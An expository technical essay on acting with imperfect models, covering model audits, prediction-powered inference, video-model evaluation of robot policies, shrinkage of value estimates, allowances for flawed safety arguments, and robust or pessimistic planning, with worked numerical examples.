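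Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, no other audit can rule out a better option with substantially fewer trials. Comparing random pairs of options is less efficient because some mistakes occur only when two particular rare options are compared. A random comparison seldom picks such a pair, and a set of 100 options contains 4,950 pairs.

The agent uses the trials to check whether the model ranks the options in the right order. A model's choices are within ε of the best in every possible set of options if and only if it never ranks one option above another whose true value is more than ε higher. Checking one such comparison takes about as many trials as making the comparison without the model, so an audit is worthwhile only when the agent will use the model for many decisions.

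An audit also applies only to the model and the kind of options the agent tested. Retraining the model or changing the source of the options makes the audit out of date. Ma and Zhao moved models audited on one image-recognition task to two others, and the agent renewed each guarantee with 120 new trials. All 24 renewed guarantees held.

### What the trials cost

Close rivals account for most of the cost of certifying a best option. If results vary with a standard deviation of σ, ruling out an option that is worse than the best by Δ takes a number of trials roughly proportional to

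(σ²/Δ²) · ln(N/δ)

where N is the number of options and δ is the accepted chance of error. An option half as far behind the best takes about four times as many trials. How much extra precision costs therefore depends on how crowded the top is. If the share of options within a distance u of the best is proportional to u, halving the tolerance roughly doubles the total cost. If that share shrinks faster than u², the cost eventually stops rising.

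Ma and Zhao tested their methods on three tasks with 17,353 options in total, all with known true scores. Two tasks were to find good settings for a learning program, and the third was to find a good design for an image-recognition network. On one of the settings tasks, a model-guided search found a good option after 94 trials on average, compared with 204 for a random search. Certifying that an option fell short of the best by no more than 5 percent of the range of scores took an average of 480,555 trials. All ten certificates were correct, but few agents could run that many trials.

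The model cannot always reduce the number of real trials needed for certification. If the agent must certify which option on a fixed list is best, and results for one option give no information about the others, every option needs its own real trials. The model helps when the agent can easily generate new options and only has to find some that are good enough.

Suppose one design in 100 is good enough. An agent that tests designs at random needs about 100 trials to find one. In Ma and Zhao's network task, the agent screened 100 designs with the model and tested only the top choice, which was good enough about one time in four. It therefore needed about four trials per good design, 25 times fewer than random testing.

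That figure leaves out 120 trials for the audit and 200 for training the model. When those are counted, screening with the model reduces the number of trials 6-fold for a project that needs 25 good designs, 14-fold for 100 and 23-fold for 1,000. These reductions are relative to random testing, and a search that learned from its real results without a screening model could achieve part of them.

The audit predicted the quality of a model's choices better than R², the usual measure of fit. Ma and Zhao trained 432 models and compared each one's audit result with its actual regret when choosing among 100 options. With 120 rounds per audit, the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.94 across six combinations of task and training data. For R², it was between 0.59 and 0.80 on the two settings tasks but only 0.38 and 0.33 on the network task. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a high correlation is unsurprising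 with enough rounds, because the audit measures something very close to regret. But it is useful to know that 120 rounds were enough for the audit to outperform R² in all six cases.

They also compared two ways of setting a minimum value that the chosen option should reach at least 80 percent of the time. A standard method set the minimum by testing 120 random options, and up to 99 percent of the model's choices fell below it. At most 15 percent fell below the minimum when the 120 trials were used to test the model's own choices instead.

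A model that fails its audit may be worth repairing, and the choice of trials matters here too. In simulations, Ma and Zhao corrected a faulty model's predictions one at a time, starting with the highest. The model passed the audit again after 50 to 530 corrections, depending on the case. When they corrected predictions in random order, the model did not pass within 6,400 corrections in any case.

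### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes an agent has already chosen a policy and only needs to estimate its value. Suppose a model simulates a robot from 1,000 random starting positions and predicts success in 80 percent of them. An engineer then runs the real robot from 50 other random positions and compares each result with the model's prediction for that position. The model predicted success in six trials where the robot failed, and its predictions were correct in the other 44. The real success rate in the 50 trials was therefore lower than the predicted rate by 6/50, or 0.12.

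Statisticians call the following way of combining the two sources prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average of all the predictions + average of (real result − prediction) in the trials

Here the estimate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. It is right on average however bad the model is, as long as the trials are a random sample of the same kinds of cases and nobody used them to build the model. The calculation resembles the doubly robust estimator, with equal weights for all the trials.

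The 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_p²/N)

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences in the n trials, and s_p is the standard deviation of the N predictions. With s_d at about 0.3 and s_p at 0.4, the margin is ±0.09. Fifty trials without the model would have a margin of ±0.13, because the results themselves have a standard deviation of 0.47. To reach ±0.09 with real trials alone, the engineer would need about 100.

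The combined estimate improves on the trials alone because it allows for luck in the choice of cases. Suppose the 50 positions happened to be slightly harder than usual, so that the model predicted 38 successes instead of the expected 40. With the same six errors, the robot would succeed 32 times, and the trials alone would give an estimated success rate of 0.64. The combined estimate would still be 0.68, because it adjusts for the model's lower predictions for these positions.

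Adding more simulations soon helps very little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 trials. Using a million predictions instead of 1,000 would shrink the margin by less than 0.01. An uninformative model can even make the margin wider than the trials alone would give. If its predictions were unrelated to the real results, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.62 and the margin would be ±0.17. The engineer can guard against this by multiplying the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1 throughout the formula, where 0 means ignoring the model.

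Ma and Zhao's proof does not rule out using predictions in the final figure as the engineer does here. The engineer uses the trials to measure how wrong the predictions are, rather than treating the predictions as measurements. The margin includes the uncertainty about that error.

The method is least reliable for rare disasters. If one run in 100 wrecks the robot, there is about a 61 percent chance that 50 trials will include no wrecks. If a success is worth 1 and a wreck is worth −100, wrecks lower the policy's average value by 1 per run, which is more than the successes add. If both the model and the trials miss the wrecks, the margin of error will not reflect this risk.

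Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) use a related correction to train AI agents that carry out machine-learning experiments. A world model grades most of the agents' attempts, and about one group of attempts in ten is also graded with real runs. The training program uses these pairs of predicted and real scores to fit a rising curve that converts predicted scores into estimates of real ones, so it can correct high and low scores by different amounts. It gives the real results more weight when the corrected predictions are still inaccurate. Training was three to four times faster than with real runs throughout, and the agents performed at least as well. Yang and colleagues also show why some real runs are needed. They derive an upper limit on the agent's final shortfall, and if biased predictions are left uncorrected, this limit includes a term that further training does not reduce.

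### Testing robot policies in video models

A robot's policy can also run inside a video model. The policy receives generated camera images and chooses an action, the model generates the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats. *WorldGym* (2025) presents a world model as this kind of test environment. According to *World-Gymnast* (2026), a WorldGym run lasts up to 40 steps, then a second model that interprets images and text judges five times whether the robot completed its task, and the majority verdict counts.

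If each of the five judgements were independently wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 6 percent of the time. But voting doesn't correct errors in the video. If the video shows the robot lifting a cup that the real gripper would have missed, all five judgements may be "success".

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* reports that the developers of WorldGym and of WorldEval, a similar system, checked whether generated success rates ranked policies in the same order as real success rates did. Researchers often measure agreement with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. *ProWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026) all report this correlation for comparisons with real robots.

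| Study | Comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | Various policies, 20 real runs each | 0.877 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies on four tasks, in batches of 20 scenes | 0.885 (average over tasks) |

These correlations are high, but they come from few policies, and the real success rates are uncertain. A policy that succeeds half the time can easily score anywhere from 30 to 70 percent in 20 runs. With six policies, a correlation of 0.983 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.85 to 0.998, if the six are a random sample.

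The tests also differ in difficulty. *ProWorld* feeds the generated images and robot positions back to the policy, so the policy has to react to the model's mistakes. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the video model receives a fixed sequence of actions from each policy, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a policy had to respond to generated images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that many models do well when they start from real images and much worse when they have to continue from their own.

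A correlation also depends on how much the policies' success rates differ. Suppose a video model's predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points. If real success rates are spread evenly between 10 and 90 percent, the correlation is about 0.92. If they are spread evenly between 75 and 85 percent, it is about 0.28, although the model is no less accurate. *PlayWorld* deliberately included policies with a wide range of success rates, so its correlation may be a poor guide for an engineer choosing between two good versions of a policy.

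A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are right. If a model overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, its predictions still have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, but describes the predictions as useful for ranking policies.

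Some tests that use a conventional simulator in place of the real robot report absolute errors. The baseline in *DreamTrue*, which often showed failed grasps as successes, had an average absolute error of 12.9 percentage points. Further training reduced this to 7.1 points over 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The remaining errors nearly cancelled, with an average overestimate of 0.4 points, so the model predicted the overall success rate much better than the rates for individual combinations. *Beckmann World Models* (Lee, Agarwal and Suh, 2026) reports an average error of 0.01 on a task scored from 0 to 1 according to how well a block covers its target.

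Training on failures can reduce the bias towards success. *ProWorld* added simulated examples of failed interactions, which lowered the inflated success rates. In *Physical Canvas*, training that also used information about the physical state raised the average correlation from 0.602 to 0.885. Most of the gain came from two of the four tasks.

Yu and colleagues argue that developers often claim more for a world model than their tests support and rarely measure how far a planner or a policy in training can exploit the model's errors.

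Prediction-powered inference can use a few real trials per policy to correct the predicted success rates. How many trials this saves depends on whether the video model predicts which runs will fail. Suppose two video models both predict a success rate of 68 percent for a policy that really succeeds 68 percent of the time. One predicts failure from the starting positions where the real robot fails, and the other predicts failure from unrelated positions. Both would contribute equally to a correlation across policies, but only the first would reduce the number of real trials needed. Similarly, in the earlier study of 45 policies per task, the model ranked the cheetah policies almost perfectly but saved no real episodes.

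## Adjusting value estimates for a model known to be wrong

Real trials can show that a model is wrong without showing how to fix it, and some decisions must be made before any trials can be run. The agent can still adjust the model's estimates before acting on them. Every adjustment depends on a number from outside the model, such as the typical size of the model's errors.

### Shrinking estimates towards an average

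A company is choosing between two projects. Projects like these are worth 100 on average, and their true values vary with a standard deviation τ of 20. An analyst values project X at 150, but her method for that kind of project has errors with a standard deviation σ of 40. She values project Y at 130 using a better method, whose errors have a σ of 10.

Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average for similar options, which statisticians call the prior mean:

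adjusted value = prior mean + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − prior mean)

The fraction is 0.2 for X and 0.8 for Y, so their adjusted values are 110 and 124, and the company should choose Y. If σ were the same for both projects, shrinkage would lower both estimates but keep their order.

The formula assumes that true values and errors both follow normal distributions. If they do, and if τ, σ and the prior mean are right, the adjusted value is the average true value of all options with that estimate. The optimizer's curse then disappears, because the agent has already allowed for the error that made an option look good. When true values and errors have equal variance, about half of the highest estimate's lead over the mean is error, and shrinkage removes that half. Smith and Winkler call this kind of correction "disciplined skepticism".

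In *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, Gelman, Rogard and Lu (2007) independently considered a similar correction for plans with many two-way choices. Picking the option with the higher estimated value at each choice is sensible, but averaging the chosen options' estimates overstates the whole plan's value.

As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, the guarantee against disappointment fails if the prior is wrong. The adjustment may still help. If the agent multiplies by a fraction w and its prior mean is wrong by b, then

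mean squared error = w²σ² + (1−w)²(τ² + b²)

Suppose that the estimation errors and the true values both have a standard deviation of 20 (σ = τ = 20). Unadjusted estimates then have a mean squared error of 400. Moving each estimate halfway to the prior mean (w = 0.5) is the correct adjustment and reduces the error to 200. A poorly chosen w of 0.2 or 0.8 still reduces it to 272. With w at 0.5, the error is 300 if the prior mean is wrong by 20, but 600 if it is wrong by 40, which is worse than no adjustment. Shrinkage also does harm if the options differ much more than the agent thinks. If τ is actually 60, moving estimates halfway to the mean gives an error of 1,000, compared with 400 for unadjusted estimates.

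An agent with many estimates can use them to work out the prior. The variance of the estimates is roughly τ² + σ². If 50 estimates have a standard deviation of 25 and σ is 20, then τ² is about 625 − 400 = 225, and the fraction is 0.36. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) develops such estimators for large online experiments with many treatments, and reports a lower mean squared error than the usual separate analysis of each treatment. However, this method cannot detect an error that all the estimates share. If the analyst overrates every project by 30, the average she shrinks them towards is also 30 too high.

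Records of other problems can also supply a prior. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) derives priors from 86 replication studies in psychology and 178 late-stage clinical trials. These priors are meant to work well across a family of problems, not to replace detailed knowledge of a particular one. The common alternative, treating all effect sizes as equally plausible, has led researchers to systematically overestimate effects.

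### Rough estimates and extravagant claims

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this reasoning to donations in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply several rough guesses together and justify acting on the result by saying it seems as likely to be too low as too high.

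In one of his examples, one restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each with the site's average score of 3.66. By that rule, the first restaurant gets 3.97 and the second 4.70. This is the same shrinkage formula, where ten represents the variance of a single review divided by the variance in true quality.

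Karnofsky then considered claims of enormous value with little evidence behind them. Suppose a person's actions have values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody claims that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is

X/(X² + 1)

so beyond X = 1, a more extravagant claim deserves less weight. A fixed discount behaves quite differently, even one that assumes a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless.

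| Claimed value X | Value after shrinkage | Value after a 99.99% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting, but argued that a normal prior is wrong for such extreme cases. The choice of prior greatly affects the result. Someone who has seen only ordinary actions might fit a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which treats a true value of 1,000 as practically impossible. Suppose that one action in 1,000 actually does 1,000 units of good and another one in 1,000 does 1,000 units of harm. A rough claim of 1,000 then has an adjusted value of about 1.4, more than a thousand times the figure in the table. Karnofsky replied that the normal prior was a more reasonable approximation than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument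 did not depend on it.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread of the prior. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities treating a parasitic disease, and assumed that these charities were among the best 5 percent. A typical charity would then spend about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

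Choosing a group of similar options can be just as hard. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and noted that nobody had those averages. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, wrote that he had meant the mathematics to show that taking estimates literally is misleading, and that using it for precise calculations was much harder. The website Coverage Critic (2019) criticised Bayesian remedies for the optimizer's curse.

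Karnofsky concluded that donors should often rely on intuition and on evidence from unrelated sources. The second recommendation follows from the formula. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1, but if 100 independent estimates with that error average 10, their average has an error of only 1 and shrinks to 5. Relying on intuition is harder to defend. One commenter argued that charities may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences.

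### Allowing for a flawed argument

Shrinkage treats a model's error as a matter of degree. Sometimes the agent also has to consider that the whole argument may fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem for unlikely disasters. A safety report gives the probability of a disaster if its argument is sound, whereas the decision maker needs

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

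Suppose the report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1 billion and the activity is worth 100, the expected loss based on the report's figure is 1, and the activity looks worthwhile. After the adjustment, the expected loss is about 1,000, which is more than the activity is worth.

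Ord and colleagues distinguish failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was wrong because his theory didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A spacecraft sent to Mars was lost in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

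A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is plausible. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time. But these rates come from other kinds of work, and many errors don't change the main conclusion.

A safety argument for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States illustrates both sides of this. The argument had about 30 steps and put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. After the accelerator had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around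 to observe its destruction. But their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues say the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the most difficult term to estimate, and they chose 1 in 1,000 only as an illustration. If the figure were one in a billion, allowing for a flaw would change nothing, but they argue that a very low figure needs its own justification. For example, if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent.

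*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for courts. It reports that a CERN physicist spoke of the probability of a black-hole disaster as below 10⁻⁴⁰. Once we include the chance of a flaw in the reasoning behind that estimate, it hardly matters whether the original figure was 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻⁹.

Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk from flaws. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail only one time in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is also 1 in 1,000, flaws add one in a billion to the estimated risk, compared with one in a million for a single argument. A later safety study for the collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that black holes would decay, that any that did not decay could not lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones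 would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Some critics worried that the reasoning would prohibit everything, since even dropping a pencil might end the world. But without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. The adjustment is also unimportant for ordinary risks, where it might change a 10 percent risk to 10.001 percent.

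After this adjustment, the agent uses the new probability like any other. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that this is not cautious enough, because people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action, even if the final probability is the same. The next methods build that hesitation into the value estimate.

### Planning for the worst case

A robust decision process replaces the model's single set of transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, and values each action by the worst of them:

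V(s) = max over a, min over P in U(s, a), of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of probabilities that the agent considers possible after taking action a in state s. The farmer whose model puts the chance of a wet year at 0.6 might consider anything from 0.45 to 0.75 possible. In the worst case, crop A is worth 20 + 80 × 0.45 = 56, so she sows crop B, which yields 60 in any weather. If her range started at 0.55, she would sow A.

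This guarantees at least the calculated value if the set contains the true model, but it can be extremely pessimistic. Suppose a third crop did badly in wet years. The formula would value A as if the year would probably be dry and the third crop as if it would probably be wet, although both face the same weather. A small allowance for error can also greatly reduce the calculated value over many steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, allowing for a breakdown risk of up to 1 percent a day roughly halves the value of the machine that earns 1 a day. Dann and colleagues object that these methods often require the agent to know the set in advance, and an agent that has learned its model from data does not know it.

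The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a more gradual version. It considers every alternative to the model but charges a penalty for implausible ones. The resulting value is

−θ log E[exp(−u/θ)]

where u is the payoff, E is the average under the model, log is the natural logarithm and θ expresses trust in the model. The same number is the lowest possible value of

average payoff under an alternative + θ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the alternative from the model)

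At θ = 50, the farmer's formula gives A a value of −50 log(0.6e⁻² + 0.4e⁻⁰·⁴), or 52.6. The alternative model that produces this value puts the chance of a wet year at 0.23. Under that alternative, A yields 38.6 on average, and the penalty for departing so far from the farmer's model adds 14.0. The table shows how the choice depends on θ.

| θ | Chance of a wet year in the worst alternative | Value of A | Crop sown |
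|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 29.2 | B |
| 50 | 0.23 | 52.6 | B |
| 200 | 0.50 | 64.1 | A |
| No limit | 0.60 | 68 | A |

B is worth 60 throughout, so the farmer switches crops when θ is about 99.

For large θ, the value is approximately the average payoff minus its variance divided by 2θ. A's variance is 1,536, so the approximation subtracts 3.8 at θ = 200. The adjustment is therefore larger for options with more variable payoffs, whether or not the model is likely to be wrong about them. With θ fixed at 50, the farmer would reject A even if her estimate of 0.6 came from a thousand years of perfect records, and her behaviour would look like an ordinary dislike of risk.

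To avoid this, she can choose θ according to how easily she could detect the worst alternative from her records. With ten years of weather records and the best rule for telling the two chances apart, she would confuse 0.6 with 0.23, the alternative at θ = 50, about 11 percent of the time, and with 0.50, the alternative at θ = 200, about 37 percent of the time. If she wants protection only against alternatives she could easily have missed, a θ near 200 is more reasonable than one near 50. With more records, she would choose a higher θ.

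Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and other economists extended the method to people who have several models and fear that none is right. Their version applies the penalty to departures from whichever model is closest. If the farmer's models put the chance at 0.6 and 0.4, A is worth only 48.3 at θ = 200, so she sows B. Adding a second plausible model can matter more than the choice of θ.

### Pessimism where data are thin

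Another kind of caution gives each option its own penalty:

cautious value = estimate − penalty for uncertainty about that option

Suppose a clinic values a familiar treatment at 60, give or take 2, and a new one at 70, give or take 15. Their cautious values are 58 and 55, so the clinic stays with the familiar treatment. If every penalty is at least as large as the actual error, then

true value of the chosen option
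≥ its cautious value
≥ cautious value of the best option
≥ true value of the best option − 2 × the best option's penalty

Regret is therefore at most twice the penalty for the best option. Even large overestimates of other options don't raise this limit, provided that their penalties are at least as large as the errors. This makes pessimism especially useful when an agent searches through many options with a model that is accurate for only some of them. The guarantee is weak if the best option is poorly understood. In the clinic's case, it only limits regret to 30 if the new treatment is best.

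Programs that learn from fixed records often use this principle. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes one such program, MOReL, which adds dead ends to its model wherever transitions are too uncertain, so that a planner has no reason to go there. Such a planner might have avoided the hidden wall that trapped the simulated cart, since few of the test runs reached it. But the safe reward was also far from where the cart started, so the same caution could have kept the cart away from the reward too.

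The hardest part is measuring the uncertainty. Many programs estimate it from the disagreement among several models, but this misses any error the models share. The gains can also be small, as in the earlier tests of image-based planners. Some researchers don't use the penalty. For example, the 2025 method that limits how far each predicted state can move is designed for long plans without explicit conservatism.

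Dann and colleagues try to repair the model instead. They set up a game in which one player looks for the policy whose value the model misjudges most, and the other adjusts the model to reduce that error. They prove that finding this policy is a reinforcement-learning problem, with the model's one-step errors as rewards. In their experiments, the method cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the model performed almost as well as possible in the real environment. The tests were small. The method also needs fresh data from the environment, so it does not help an agent that has only old records.

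When trying an action takes little time and risks little harm, an agent may do better with optimism than pessimism. Programs such as R-Max treat unfamiliar actions as promising, try them and learn from the results. A pessimistic agent avoids them, so it may never learn that it undervalued them, a problem known as the hot stove effect.

### Shortening the horizon

An agent can also keep its estimates as they are but plan less far ahead, so that errors have fewer steps in which to build up. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculate how far it can safely plan. They accept that the model will put some policies in the wrong order, but want to rule out any value inversion in which one policy is better by more than ε in reality and worse by more than ε in the model. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, the longest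 effective horizon with this guarantee is

H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. A tolerance of 1 equals the most an agent can earn in one step.

The proof uses the tight version of the simulation lemma. For an inversion of this size, the two policies' value errors must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. With an effective horizon of h, the lemma limits every error to h(h−1)δ/(1+(h−1)δ). Setting this limit equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula.

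| Transition error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 74 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 227 |

When ε is 1, a horizon ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), always slightly underestimates the usable horizon, giving 10 steps instead of 11 in the main example.

Any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same δ. Suppose a machine has two maintenance routines, one that prevents breakdowns and one that allows a 1 percent daily risk of a permanent breakdown. The model mistakes each routine for the other, so it swaps their values. With a horizon of 100 days, the good routine is worth 100 and the bad one 50.25. With a horizon of 11 days, the values are 11 and 10, so the inversion is exactly 1.

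The guarantee does not cover rewards beyond the horizon. An effective horizon of 11 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. An investment that costs 1 now and returns 3 after 20 steps has a net value of −0.55 at that discount factor, but +1.45 at 0.99. An agent whose true horizon is 100 steps would therefore turn down a good investment if it planned with a horizon of 11, even if its model predicted the return perfectly. In the worst case, it would lose 100 − 11 = 89 by planning with the shorter horizon. The agent also needs to know δ, the largest error in any state, which is hard to establish without testing the model everywhere.

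### What caution costs and who checks the settings

These cautious adjustments give up value when the model is right. The farmer who sows B loses 8 a year if the chance of a wet year really is 0.6, and saves 8 if it is 0.4, so choosing B is worthwhile on average only if she thinks 0.4 is at least as likely as 0.6. Caution also makes things worse when a model is already too pessimistic, like the one that underrated the best walking policy.

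Shrinkage is less open to this objection. With the right prior, it gives the best estimate of average value, and it raises unusually low estimates as well as lowering high ones. Worst-case methods give up average value in exchange for a guarantee, which makes most sense when the agent cannot recover from a mistake. If a bad harvest would only be unpleasant, the farmer can include the unpleasantness in her rewards and leave θ high.

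The other main objection is that the agent replaces an unchecked model with an unchecked prior, θ or set of models. This would be serious if the agent needed exact settings, but often it only needs to know which side of a threshold they fall on. The table gives the threshold for the farmer's choice under each method, assuming crop A is worth 52 both on average in her district and if her model is flawed.

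| Method | She should sow B if |
|---|---|
| Shrinkage | The model's errors vary more than true values in the district (σ > τ) |
| Allowance for a flaw | The model is more likely than not to be flawed |
| Worst case | The chance of a wet year could be below 0.5 |
| Penalised value | θ is below about 99 |

A farmer with a century of good local records can reject most of these conditions with some confidence. A farmer with only three years of records can't rule out a chance below 0.5, so under the worst-case rule she would sow B. She may still prefer A if she is willing to risk a loss for a higher average, and no formula can determine whether she should be.

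Doubts about an adjustment don't justify ignoring it. Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own method, supposing a 90 percent chance that it is wrong and that the safety report's risk estimate of one in a billion should stand. The remaining 10 percent chance that their method is right still raises the estimated risk to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.
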